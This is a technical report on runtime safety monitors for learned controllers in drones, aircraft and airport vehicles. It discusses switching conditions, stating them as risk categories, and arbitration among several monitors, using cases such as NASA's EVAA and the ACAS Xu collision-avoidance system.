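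The guarantee requires a valid certificate and an accurate model. Finding a certificate is often the hardest part. Automatic methods work well for systems that polynomials can describe. Damare and colleagues used such a method to obtain polynomial certificates with 41, 67 and 92 terms for three versions of the network. An engineer can calculate the value of such a polynomial but can't picture the boundary it describes.

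#### Checking a learned certificate during operation

Developers can also train a neural network to serve as the certificate, but they then have to verify the network. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) used an existing tool to check certificates of different sizes before operation, for a satellite approaching another in orbit. The tool took 50 seconds to check a network with two layers of eight neurons and 253 seconds to check one with four such layers. After two hours, it had not finished checking one with eight layers of 16 neurons.

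They propose checking only the part of the certificate that the satellite could soon need. At each step, the monitor calculates the region that the satellite could reach and verifies the certificate there. If the monitor observes the satellite every ε seconds and the fallback needs *H* seconds to act, each check must cover the next

2ε + *H*

seconds and finish within ε. The extra time covers the period during which the monitor is still calculating and the period until the next result is ready. Under these conditions, they prove that the monitor will warn before the satellite enters a region where the certificate is invalid. After one warning the monitor never declares the certificate valid again, so this design has no automatic return rule.

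The checks took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, well within the satellite's 100-millisecond control interval. But the proof requires every check to finish on time, and a low average doesn't show that they all do.

Looking further ahead also produced many more warnings. For a certificate the offline tool had found faulty, the monitor warned in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. A warning means that the proof fails somewhere the satellite could go. The satellite might have stayed safe anyway, so some of these interventions may have been needless. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that if the satellite is already close to the boundary, the warning may come too late for the fallback to help.

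### Checking a stored plan at every step

Methods that depend on a verified fallback are difficult to use where nobody can prove one in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace that proof with a check at every step. The monitor always holds a stored plan, a list of commands that it has already found to be safe. Each cycle has four steps:

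1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. A backup planner, which may also be unverified, proposes a plan that begins with that command.
3. The monitor simulates the plan. If the system stays safe throughout, and would remain safe if it repeated the last command forever, the new plan replaces the stored one.
4. The system carries out the first command in the stored plan and removes it from the list, unless it is the only one left.

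The airport vehicle could start with a plan to stand still. Each new plan would be to carry out the learned controller's command for one cycle and then brake to a halt. If the command would leave too little room to brake, the monitor would reject the new plan, and the vehicle would follow the rest of the previous plan, which is to brake.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the learned controller and the planner produce, as long as the first plan is safe and the monitor accepts only safe plans. The system always has a safe plan stored, and only another safe plan can replace it. If the monitor runs out of time, it keeps the old plan. They also prove that the learned controller keeps full control if its commands always leave a way to safety, the planner always finds it and the monitor always recognises it.

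Miller and colleagues list this safety guarantee as conditional, because a state can be safe for the moment without being recoverable. Mehmood and colleagues seem to have answered that objection by requiring each plan to remain safe after its last command. The designer then has to show that the final state is permanently safe. This is easy to show for a parked vehicle. For aircraft, Mehmood and colleagues use a geometric argument that the aircraft are flying nearly level and moving steadily apart.

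The main test simulated F-16s flying towards one another across a circle. The backup planner was a set of neural networks that give turning advice, originally for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, two came within 175 feet of each other when only the networks were used. With the stored-plan monitor, the aircraft stayed at least 1,602 feet apart, above the required 1,500. With four aircraft, both arrangements were safe, but the closest distance was 5,342 feet with the networks alone and 1,600 feet with the monitor, because the monitor made smaller changes to the intended paths. The paper does not report how much of the time the main controller was in charge.

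With 15 aircraft, the smallest distance was 1,500.5 feet. That half-foot margin is enough only when the simulation used for checking matches the simulated aircraft exactly. Real aircraft would need a larger margin. The monitor can allow for uncertainty by calculating reachable sets. The calculation took about 2 milliseconds with seven simulated robots, but the sets grew over time because a fixed list of commands cannot correct for disturbances.

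Computing time could also be a problem. The software simulated one aircraft at about 55 times real speed, and the system made a new decision every two seconds. One processor simulating 15 aircraft in turn could cover only about 7 seconds of flight between decisions, but crossing the circle took almost two minutes. A practical system would need faster software or several processors.

Control returns to the learned controller as soon as the monitor accepts a new plan, so control can switch back and forth quickly. When 12 simulated robots crossed a circle, the monitor rejected the proposed plan ten times, but every robot reached its target without a collision.

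An applicant would have to explain how this design fits ASTM's standard, which requires an assured fallback. The applicant could argue that the fallback is the checked plan, not the planner, so the monitor and its model of the vehicle need the assurance. The monitor can record which plan it rejected and where the simulation showed a danger, although it produces no fixed threshold.

### Switching rules found by reinforcement learning

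Developers can also let a program find the switching rule by trial and error. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) does this for a simulated drone that had to stay inside a box-shaped geofence. The fallback turned off the rotors and opened a parachute. The autopilot could not resume after that, so the system needed no rule for switching back.

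The program scored two actions, continuing and opening the parachute, and chose the one with the higher score. Each score was a weighted sum of nine quantities: the distance to the geofence in three directions, the speed in three directions, the wind in two, and whether the parachute was already open. Training adjusted the weights. The penalty was 1 point for leaving the geofence and α for opening the parachute, where the designer chose α. If α is 0.1, opening the parachute is worthwhile when the chance of leaving the geofence exceeds roughly one in ten.

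The switching rule is a weighted sum rather than a neural network so that people can understand and verify it. Early in training, the program tried actions at random and so opened the parachute in every flight. Starting from flights that used a simpler rule, which opened the parachute at a fixed distance from the geofence, solved this problem.

Random winds would have pushed the unprotected drone out of the box in about a quarter of flights. The learned rule balanced keeping the drone inside against avoiding unnecessary parachute openings better than the fixed-distance rule did. Lazarus and colleagues show this comparison only as a plotted curve, and they offer no proof of safety.

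A weighted sum also can't fit every threshold. The airport vehicle's trigger distance grows roughly with the square of its speed. A rule that adds fixed multiples of distance and speed could match the correct threshold at 5 and 15 metres per second, but it would trigger about 4 metres too early at 10 metres per second and more than 12 metres too late at 20. Adding the square of the speed to the list would fix this, but the designer has to know to include it.

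#### Making safety part of the reward

Miller and colleagues use reinforcement learning to keep the learned controller in charge for as long as possible. Their program earns a reward for every step under that controller and receives a penalty if the system enters an unsafe state. They calculate how large the penalty must be:

penalty = *r*<sub>max</sub> / (γ<sup>*n*</sup>(1 − γ)).

Here *r*<sub>max</sub> is the largest reward for one step, *n* is the number of possible states, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With this penalty, no amount of reward can compensate for becoming unsafe. They prove that if the best possible switching rule has a total reward of zero or more, it is safe, and no other safe rule earns more.

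A realistic system has too many states for this formula to be practical, so the experiments use the maximum number of steps in a run in place of *n*. With 400 steps, a reward of 1 and their γ of 0.995, the penalty is about 1,485. The argument then covers only runs of that length. It also applies only to the best possible rule, which training isn't guaranteed to find.

They compared the learned switch with one that used reachability analysis. The table gives the percentage of time the untrusted controller was in charge.

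| Simulated task | Reachability analysis | Learned switch |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind another car | 12–19 | 54–72 |
| Following a turning vehicle | 20–36 | 48–53 |
| The same, with an obstacle | 76–78 | 49–54 |
| Following an aircraft among obstacles | 65–66 | 86–89 |
| Four vehicles following a leader | 54 | 47 |

The learned switch increased use of the untrusted controller in three tasks and reduced it in two. Miller and colleagues conclude that training produced a safe rule in those two tasks, but not the best one. In the aircraft task, the learned switch took 3 to 4 milliseconds per decision instead of about 180 to 190.

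The switch caused no safety violations in 100 randomised trials of each task. But a switch that failed in 3 per cent of trials would still have about a one in twenty chance of completing 100 trials without a failure. A certifier would need much stronger evidence for a safety monitor.

Part of the potential gain comes from trusting the learned controller. Miller and colleagues give an example in which the learned controller enters a state from which the fallback could not recover, but then returns to safety by itself. A conventional monitor would forbid this, while the best rule under their method allows it. If developers later retrain the controller and it no longer returns, the switching rule becomes unsafe. The applicant would therefore have to prove the safety mechanism again whenever the controller is updated.

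The learned switch is a neural network with about 530,000 to 2.1 million parameters, so it raises the same certification problem as the controller it supervises. A designer could put a conventional monitor behind it to make the final decision. The learned switch could then only trigger the fallback earlier than the monitor would, so it could not increase the learned controller's time in control.

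## Stating the switching condition as risk categories

A certifier who sees the baggage vehicle's formula may ask what it means in words. An answer such as "The fallback takes over when the vehicle gets dangerously close" is impossible to check, because two inspectors may disagree about what is dangerously close. A readable category has to be exact enough that any two people who know the speed and the distance would put the vehicle in the same category without running the software. The applicant and the certifier should agree on this standard early. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024) notes that "explainability" and "interpretability" have different and sometimes conflicting meanings across authors and fields.

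### Hazard, consequence and urgency

A designer can sort dangers by hazard, such as terrain, traffic or a boundary. This suits the mathematics, because Hobbs and colleagues write a system's safety limits as a list of inequalities, and each hazard can have its own. In their traffic example, a wingman must stay at least 30 metres from the lead aircraft. A reader can tell from the hazard which sensors matter and often which fallback will respond, but not when it will take over. A wingman 31 metres away may be closing too fast to turn aside, so "closer than 30 metres" would not work as a trigger.

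Safety assessors sort failures by consequence. Hobbs and colleagues list losses ranging from a failed mission and property damage to injury and death, which an applicant could group as harm to the mission, the vehicle or people. Consequences help to set assurance levels and priorities among monitors, but they make poor triggers for the switch because a monitor can't measure them. For example, a drone that crosses a boundary may come down in an empty field or a playground, and a monitor can't tell which from the drone's position and speed alone.

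Urgency categories based on the time or distance left come closest to a switching condition because a trigger threshold is already a limit of this kind, as with the named speed limits on European trains. Urgency still has to be defined relative to a hazard and a fallback. "Four seconds left" could mean four seconds until the aircraft hits the ground or four seconds until a pull-up can no longer save it, and only the second is useful to a monitor.

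A usable statement of the switching condition gives both the hazard and how urgent it is: "If the drone is 4 seconds or less from the boundary at its present speed, the monitor opens the parachute." The consequence of crossing the boundary explains why the rule exists.

### A test for the translation

Let *N* be the set of states in which the exact switching condition calls the fallback, and *C* the set of states that the wording places in a triggering category. The translation is sound if

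*N* ⊆ *C*,

which means that every state that needs the fallback is in a category that triggers it. States in *C* but not in *N* cause early interventions, and an applicant may decide to accept some of them. A state in *N* but not in *C* is a missed intervention. Any rounding must therefore make *C* larger.

This applies even to decimal places. The vehicle's threshold at 15 metres per second is 52.417 metres, so rounding it to 52.4 makes it 17 millimetres too short. That is trivial compared with a 2-metre position error, but a printed rule should still use 52.5 or 53, because a reviewer who accepts small roundings in the wrong direction has no obvious limit on how large an error to allow.

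The rule for returning control needs the opposite rounding, because the wording must permit a return only in states where the exact rule also permits one. For both rules, the applicant also has to state what happens when a measurement is missing, since a vehicle whose distance sensor has failed belongs to no distance category. Zheng and colleagues recommend that the interface between a learned component and the rest of the system define units, coordinate systems and the treatment of unknown values.

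Switching earlier is usually more cautious, but not always. NASA's proof for a fixed-wing drone required an inner circle more than 280 metres in radius. An engineer who shrank the circle to 250 metres for extra safety would make the monitor call the fallback in a situation the proof does not cover. *C* must therefore also stay within the region where the fallback works.

### What speed bands cost

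The baggage vehicle's exact thresholds are 10.8 metres at 5 metres per second, 27.4 at 10 and 52.4 at 15. An engineer can turn these into categories by dividing the speeds into bands and giving each band one distance. The band from 10 to 15 metres per second must use 52.4 metres, because the vehicle needs that much room at 15. At 10 metres per second, the fallback therefore intervenes 25 metres earlier than it needs to.

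Narrower bands reduce this waste but require more rules. The averages below treat all speeds up to 15 metres per second as equally likely.

| Width of each band | Number of rules | Earliest intervention, compared with the exact rule | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 1 | 50.0 m early | 31.3 m early |
| 5 m/s | 3 | 25.0 m early | 9.0 m early |
| 2.5 m/s | 6 | 13.5 m early | 4.3 m early |
| 1 m/s | 15 | 5.7 m early | 1.7 m early |
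| 0.5 m/s | 30 | 2.9 m early | 0.8 m early |

Thirty rules fit on a page, but the number of rules multiplies with each quantity added to the switching condition. Six speed bands and four classes of road surface make 24 rules, and five quantities with six bands each make 7,776.

The band edges also have to allow for speedometer error. If the speedometer can read half a metre per second low, a vehicle that appears to be travelling at just under 10 metres per second may really be travelling at almost 10.5. It then needs 29.5 metres, but the rule for the lower band allows only 27.4. The engineer therefore has to move every edge down by half a metre per second.

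Choosing a better quantity can help more than adding bands. At 15 metres per second, 52.4 metres is about 3.5 seconds away, and at lower speeds the vehicle generally needs less time. The category "the aircraft is 3.5 seconds away or less at the present speed" works down to about 1 metre per second. Below that, the vehicle seems to have plenty of time even if the position error takes up all the remaining distance. Adding "or 3.5 metres away or less" covers this case.

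That single sentence is sound for every speed up to 15 metres per second. The fallback acts at most about 8 metres early, and 5.2 metres early on average, which is comparable to using six bands. The statement must include the speed limit, because at 20 metres per second the same condition would trigger the fallback almost 16 metres too late.

#### Why a high match rate can mislead

Researchers often measure a simplified rule by its fidelity, the percentage of cases in which it agrees with the original. For the baggage vehicle, suppose all speeds up to 15 metres per second and all distances up to 200 metres are equally likely. The mistaken formula that assumes a steady speed during the delay agrees with the correct one in 98.5 per cent of cases, while the 3.5-second rule agrees in only 97.4 per cent.

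By that measure the mistaken formula is better, but whenever it disagrees, it triggers too late, whereas the 3.5-second rule triggers too early. A certifier should therefore ask for separate counts of late and early triggers, and the late count should be zero.

### Which conditions people can put into words

A short formula with two or three measured quantities translates well into risk categories. The vehicle's formula needs only speed and distance, since the delay, braking rate and other values are fixed in advance. A weighted sum, like the one used to trigger a drone's parachute in an earlier study, is harder to translate. A reader can do the arithmetic, but no single quantity has its own threshold, because a stronger wind can outweigh a greater distance from the boundary.

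The polynomial certificates for the simulated microgrid have dozens of terms and can't be read this way. An engineer could look for a simple range of voltages and currents inside the polynomial's boundary, have the monitor trigger outside that range, and use a solver to check whether *N* ⊆ *C*. This approximation might give up much of the operating range that the polynomial allows.

The stored-plan monitor of Mehmood and colleagues accepts a command only if it has found a plan for staying safe afterwards. An inspector can judge whether this rule is sensible, but cannot tell from it whether the monitor will accept the next command, even if they know the position and speed of 15 aircraft.

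Some conditions are partly readable. *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* (Baheri, Ren and colleagues, 2022) proposes a drone monitor that tests written rules, such as staying inside a geofence, against predicted positions. Predicting every possible path in flight would take too long, so engineers calculate beforehand how far the drone could move, typically over the next 5 to 20 seconds, for each range of speed and acceleration. The monitor looks up this movement in a table and adds it to the current position. The reader can understand the rule that every position the drone could reach must be inside the fence, but has to trust the table for which positions those are.

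Neural certificates and learned switches can't be described both exactly and usefully, because a short description of such a network would be a different rule that only resembles it.

A rule that is easy to read is not necessarily safe. For example, Miller and colleagues showed with a counterexample that rules of the form "switch if the learned controller would cause a collision within one second" can trigger the switch too late.

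### Extracting decision trees

A program can also look for the categories. It usually produces a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a category. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from a "shield", a table of the actions that a learned controller may take in each state of a simplified model. For every action, they calculate the probability of breaking the safety rule within a set number of steps, assuming that the controller behaves as safely as possible afterwards. The designer chooses the highest acceptable risk, ε. Each state then belongs to one of four categories:

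- Safe: every action has a risk of ε or less.
- Critical: some actions have a risk of ε or less, and others exceed it.
- Dangerous: every action exceeds ε, but the system has not yet broken the safety rule.
- Unsafe: the system has broken the rule.

These categories express urgency by the choices that remain instead of the time left. An applicant who adopted them would have to set the monitor to switch to the fallback in critical states, before the learned controller carries out a forbidden action. If the monitor waited for a dangerous state, even the fallback's action would exceed the permitted risk. The applicant would also have to recalculate the risks using the actual fallback, which may not be able to behave as safely as the definitions assume.

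Rieder and colleagues first build a tree that gives the risk category, then smaller trees that show which actions the shield allows. The tree sizes below count both the questions and the final answers.

| Simulated task | Entries in the shield | One tree for the whole shield | Category tree | Average follow-up tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on two lanes at varying speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
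| Driving on three lanes at varying speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing an aircraft | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing on slippery ground | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

The category trees classify every state in the model correctly (100 per cent fidelity). A person can read the nine-part tree in a minute. It is short partly because the researchers supplied useful questions, such as how much room would remain if the car accelerated. The reader sees one number, but the software must calculate it and someone must verify the calculation. Rieder and colleagues say that another such question would greatly shrink the three-lane tree, but writing it would take more knowledge of the driving task.

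A tree that matches its model perfectly can also have a rounding problem. In the taxiing task, the modelled aircraft turns in steps of 5 degrees, so its heading error is always a multiple of 5. The tree tests whether the error is more than 12 degrees, which separates 10 from 15, but a threshold of 11 or 14 would match the model equally well. A real aircraft can be 11 degrees off course, a case the model does not contain, so a cautious statement would use 10. On slippery ground, where the aircraft sometimes turns further than intended, the tree's threshold is 7 and the cautious one is 5.

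The paper also gives the permitted distance from the centreline as 0.8 metres in one place and 80 decimetres, or 8 metres, in another. The program that builds the tree would work with either figure, but someone who knows how wide a taxiway is could ask which is right.

Trees get larger when hazards are close together. Rieder and colleagues tested random grids on which the controller had to avoid holes. When holes covered about 4 per cent of the grid, the trees stayed small even for large grids. At 20 per cent they grew, because neighbouring holes interacted and made it harder to separate critical states from dangerous ones. An aircraft near both a hillside and other traffic may cause the same difficulty.

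#### Merging table cells

*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) shrinks a table into an exactly equivalent one by merging neighbouring cells that allow the same actions into larger rectangular regions. This reduced 1,430,000 cells to 2,972 regions for a game where a player has to keep a ball bouncing, 136,800 to 571 for a voltage converter, and 40,000 to 60 for a simple game about reaching a goal in time. The aim was to fit the rules onto small onboard computers, and 2,972 regions are still too many for a person to read carefully.

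Replacing height with energy helped far more. When they described the ball by its energy and speed, the table needed only 1,300 cells, which they merged into 79 regions. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) reports similar savings in other tasks, and a further 10- to 100-fold reduction from converting the smaller tables to decision trees. As with time in the vehicle example, one well-chosen quantity replaces many combinations of the original ones. But people can see height and may have to calculate energy, so the shorter rule isn't necessarily easier to use.

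Brorholt and colleagues also show how restrictive coarse bands can be. A coarser grid allowed the player fewer actions, and with a sufficiently coarse grid the program could not consider any action safe.

Exact merging preserves any mistakes in the original table. The program filled in the tables by simulating a few points in each cell, so it could have missed a dangerous case. The ball never stopped in 10,000 test runs, which puts the probability of failure in a run below about 0.05 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. That is good evidence for a game, but much weaker than a proof.

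### A hard case from collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones and air taxis. Every second it uses lookup tables to choose one of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The tables take up about 4 gigabytes, which is a lot for an aircraft computer. Neural networks can approximate the tables in much less memory, but the networks sometimes give different advice.

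Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, propose a hybrid in which a network gives the advice wherever they can prove that it agrees with the tables. An extract from the tables takes over in the remaining regions, and the list of those regions is the switching condition.

To find them, the team fixed the speeds of both aircraft. They divided the other three quantities, which are the distance to the other aircraft, its direction and its heading, into 304,000 boxes. A network passed in a box if

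advice the network could give ⊆ advice the tables give.

Verification programs tested every box, which took two to three days of computing for each network design. A failed box might cover encounters with another aircraft between 4,000 and 5,000 feet away, 10 to 15 degrees to the right, on a certain range of headings, so an inspector can easily tell whether a given encounter falls inside it.

The length of the list depends on the network. Each box takes 24 bytes to store, and the team's two best designs needed about 4 kilobytes, or roughly 170 boxes. At a minute per box, an inspector could read them all in under three hours. An earlier network needed 974 kilobytes, or about 40,000 boxes, which would take about 17 working weeks.

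Even the short list covers only one pair of speeds. Including all the speed ranges gives about 36.8 million boxes. If the same share failed, the list for a better network would grow from 170 to about 20,000. Damour and colleagues justify the fixed speeds as the worst case most of the time. That is a reasonable way to limit an experiment, but a certifier applying the soundness test would need to know about the cases where they are not.

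The tables take over wherever nobody has proved that the network agrees with them. That summary of the rule is accurate, and a certifier can assess it as a principle, while the list determines whether the tables take over in a particular encounter. But no description between the general principle and the full list explains why one box is listed and its neighbour isn't. Listed boxes aren't necessarily more dangerous than the others, so calling them "high risk" would mislead a pilot.

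An applicant could replace the list with a few large regions that enclose every failed box. Authorities have already recognised the tables as the standard, so using them more often would require more memory but would not reduce safety. But if the failed boxes are scattered, the large regions may include most close encounters and leave the network to handle only the easy ones.

### Whether plain statements help reviewers find mistakes

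The best direct evidence is discouraging. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to decide whether rules for robots playing capture the flag guaranteed a win, allowed a loss or were impossible to follow. The rules used signal temporal logic, a notation for how measured values may change over time. Participants saw each rule as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree.

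On average, participants got 45 per cent of the answers right. Half of the rules were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent. The format made no significant difference, although participants tended to prefer the English version. The most worrying result for certification is that participants were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan.

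People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. In a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried active learning as an aid, but the logic remained tricky, as the subtitle indicates.

These tasks were harder than checking a stopping distance because participants had to consider every plan that a rule allowed. Most participants also had no training in formal methods. Siu and colleagues decline to apply their figures directly to real-world validation, but their results undermine the assumption that a rule becomes checkable once someone writes it in English or draws it as a tree. They reviewed 25 papers that claimed such notations were understandable, and none had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

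Nobody appears to have tested whether risk categories help certifiers find mistakes in a switching condition. Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by tree size and leave a user study to future work.

Until someone runs such a study, applicants can at least avoid the conditions that misled participants. Siu and colleagues recommend asking reviewers which of several rules is valid, showing examples of the behaviour each rule produces, and training people to look for violations. For the baggage vehicle, applicants could ask a reviewer to find a speed and distance at which the fallback would act too late, which is a better question than whether the rule looks right.

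Rieder and colleagues already generate suitable examples. In one, a vehicle is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. If the vehicle keeps its speed, it reaches position 5, and from there it hits the obstacle within two steps even if it brakes. An applicant could attach two similar examples to each category boundary, one just inside it and one just outside.

### Readable statement or checked proof

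Some engineers would conclude that certifiers should rely on proofs instead. A proof covers every state in the model, including those a reader would overlook, and it applies to the exact condition rather than a rounded one. Proofs are also becoming available for more kinds of system. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer) links neural controllers to safety envelopes written in logic, so that a proof can cover operation over unlimited time. If people approve faulty rules more often than not, a readable version of the condition may only give them false confidence.

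The weakness of this view is that a program checks a proof against premises that people chose. The mistaken 47-metre threshold for the baggage vehicle is provably correct if the vehicle never accelerates during the delay, so a proof checker would accept it. A driver who read "we assume that the vehicle holds its speed until the brakes act" might well object. A hazard that the applicant forgot to list won't appear in the proof either, but an experienced pilot may notice that it is missing.

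The proof is the better evidence that the condition keeps the vehicle safe under the stated assumptions. Readable categories help certifiers judge whether the assumptions, hazards and fallback are the right ones. The applicant can connect the two by proving *N* ⊆ *C*. This takes a few lines of algebra for the vehicle, and for a finite table a computer can test every entry.

The applicant still has to decide which version the monitor will run. If the monitor runs the exact condition while the documents describe the categories, the documents are wrong for every state in *C* but not in *N*. A reader would expect a vehicle travelling at 8 metres per second to brake 28 metres from the aircraft, but it would not brake until about 20 metres.

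Running the readable rule removes this discrepancy, and its only drawback is earlier intervention. For a baggage vehicle, stopping up to 8 metres early is probably worth it. For a fighter aircraft, intervening early would not be worth it, since pilots switch off a system that interrupts them too often. In that case the monitor should run the exact condition, and the applicant should present the categories as an outer limit, meaning that the fallback may act inside them but never needs to act outside them.

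## Ranking the risks when several monitors call for action

A switching condition written for one hazard doesn't specify what to do when a second condition holds at the same time. Suppose a cargo drone with nobody aboard is flying up a valley, with a hillside ahead to its left and a light aircraft approaching from its right. The terrain monitor calls for a right turn, towards the aircraft, while the traffic monitor calls for a left turn, towards the hillside. Both monitors' rules are sound, but the switch can carry out only one of the turns.

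ASTM requires the safety monitor to send the switch exactly one selection at any moment. A designer who uses several monitors must add an "arbitrator", which evaluates each monitor's recommendation and selects a fallback. The designer must also have a priority scheme for choosing among the available fallbacks, and ASTM's only example is choosing the one with the lowest-risk outcome. The designer could not avoid these requirements by building two complete run-time assurance systems, one for terrain and one for traffic, because the standard covers several systems only if they do not compete to produce the same output.

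The first edition gave slightly more guidance. The marked-up copy of ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) shows a deleted passage that listed factors for designers to consider: the aircraft's state, the relative outcomes and the differences in recovery time. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the revised standard calls for a clear priority logic but doesn't prescribe one. They also say that arbitration between monitors needs more research.

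### NASA's Moral Compass

Some of ASTM's requirements for multiple monitors draw on NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), software that NASA intends mainly for drones. EVAA grew out of Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground collision avoidance system. Mark Skoog, who led the work, described it in an interview for Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021).

Each EVAA monitor handles one hazard. When the aircraft is about to cross a monitor's boundary, the monitor requests a manoeuvre and calculates the consequence of not getting control. The calculation uses a separate set of "rules of behavior", which give weights to different kinds of harm. A selector called the Moral Compass then gives control to the monitor with the highest consequence. In a diagram by Hook and Skoog, the ordinary mission guidance also has a consequence, so the mission and the hazards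 can be ranked on the same scale.

According to NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software*, the rules put human safety before property and property before the mission. They may let a drone crash to spare a piloted aircraft. Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* labels an air collision "loss of life", a ground collision "loss of property" and a failure to keep normal separation from other aircraft "behavioral".

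With those labels, the drone in the valley turns right while the light aircraft is still some way off, because losing the drone outranks poor separation. If a collision with the aircraft then becomes imminent, the traffic monitor reports a risk of loss of life and the drone turns back towards the hillside. These labels suit a drone, but the same monitors would need different rules on a light aircraft, where hitting the ground would probably kill the pilot.

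#### Why the designers split the monitors

Hook and Skoog argue that several simple monitors are more robust and easier to verify than one "mother of all" monitor. Skoog told Aviation Week that a single algorithm guarding against every hazard would become as hard to certify as an AI system. *Traveler Trustworthy Autonomy*, an early statement of the design by Skoog, limits each module to one safety function. Pilots also divide the task, checking the ground and then the traffic around them.

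Splitting the monitors also makes it easier to add new ones. EVAA uses the same code to avoid aircraft, terrain, obstacles and closed airspace. Skoog thought the team could have a weather monitor running in simulation in about four weeks.

The drawback of separate monitors is that each one's trigger threshold is set for a fallback that takes over at once. If the Moral Compass delays the terrain fallback for three seconds, the drone may leave the safety envelope for terrain, and the proof of that fallback no longer applies. Even inside both envelopes, the drone may be able to avoid either the hillside or the aircraft but not both. A single monitor that covered both hazards could act before the drone reached such a position. An applicant who splits the monitors therefore has to show that flights will rarely reach one. EVAA's separation monitor should help, since it acts earlier than the collision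 monitor.

### A conflict in numbers

Suppose the rules of behavior assign 100 points to each death, 20 to the loss of the drone and 30 to the loss of a light aircraft (these scores are invented). If the hillside is bare, refusing the terrain monitor means losing only the drone, which scores 20 points. Refusing the traffic monitor means losing the drone, the light aircraft and the two people aboard it, which scores 250. The Moral Compass therefore gives control to the traffic monitor, and the drone turns left into the hillside. Small changes to the scores would not alter this choice, and the reason for it is easy to see.

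Now put a mountain hut on the hillside, with two people inside, and assign 25 points to the loss of the hut.

| Harm | Points each | If the terrain monitor is refused | If the traffic monitor is refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death on the ground | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| Death in the air | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| Loss of the drone | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Loss of the light aircraft | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Loss of the hut | 25 | 25 | 0 |
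| Total | | 245 | 250 |

The traffic monitor's total is still higher, by 5 points, so the drone hits the hut. But an authority might decide that people on the ground deserve slightly more protection, since they did not choose to fly. If it raises the score for a death on the ground by 3 per cent, from 100 to 103, the terrain monitor's total becomes the higher one, at 251. The drone then turns right and hits the aircraft, killing the two people on board instead of the two in the hut.

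When scores are this close, fluctuating estimates can also cause trouble. If the ranking keeps switching, the drone will start to turn left, then right, and fly more or less straight ahead. The designer needs a rule for ties, and the monitor in control should keep control until another monitor's score is higher by a set margin, much as a gap between the trigger and return distances stops a vehicle from jerking.

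Choosing the highest score doesn't always minimise the harm. Suppose a left turn would also take the drone over a nature reserve, and a geofence monitor reports 60 points for that. With the original weights, the points against a left turn now total 245 + 60 = 305, compared with 250 against a right turn. The traffic monitor still has the highest single score, so the drone turns left. Skoog's diagram of EVAA's second phase includes the label "Non-Viable Maneuvers by Consequence", which suggests that the Moral Compass also takes account of manoeuvres that other monitors rule out. That might prevent this mistake, but an applicant would have to explain exactly how.

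### What NASA flew and what it simulated

NASA began flight tests of EVAA's first phase on a small drone in May 2017. Skoog reports that the software resolved conflicts between monitors in flight, and gives the example of control passing among waypoint following, a geofence function and ground collision avoidance. The course included a 600-foot obstacle and a no-fly zone. Hook and Skoog also list a forced-landing function from this phase, but no traffic monitor. The flights therefore tested handing control to one of several monitors, but not the conflict between terrain and traffic.

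The second phase added the traffic monitor. NASA planned to fly it on the HQ-90, a drone of about 120 pounds that takes off vertically, and to introduce the software in four builds. The first build only read the sensors. In the second, an operator used a switch to start an avoidance manoeuvre, which showed how much room each manoeuvre needed. The third let EVAA react to terrain and other aircraft by itself, and the fourth added forced landing, geofencing and other monitors.

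The pandemic stopped the team from completing the flight tests, so they connected the flight hardware to a simulator. NASA says that in simulation EVAA avoided mid-air collisions at a rate well above the standards then being considered for small drones. The abstract of *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021) reports that EVAA also resolved priority conflicts between simultaneous hazards, in ways that could exceed human abilities.

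A simulator is a reasonable place to test a choice between two collisions, and it can show that the Moral Compass follows its rules. It is less useful for showing that the monitors will supply correct scores in flight, because the hut may be missing from the map and a radar can't count the people in an aircraft.

### Ranking without weights

A strict priority order avoids adding up different kinds of harm. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe one that the company nuTonomy used for its self-driving cars. Each rule is a function *r* that measures how badly an outcome violates it, and zero means full compliance. For a speed limit, *r* could be the time the car spends above the limit. For harm to people, it could be the kinetic energy that a collision transfers to their bodies. A "rulebook" ranks these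 rules. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if

for every rule *r* with *r*(*x*) > *r*(*y*), there is a higher-ranked rule *r*′ with *r*′(*x*) < *r*′(*y*).

One outcome can rank above another despite doing worse on a rule only if it does better on a more important rule. When the rules form a single list, the car compares outcomes on the top rule and moves to the next only if they tie, so it can always choose, even when every outcome is terrible.

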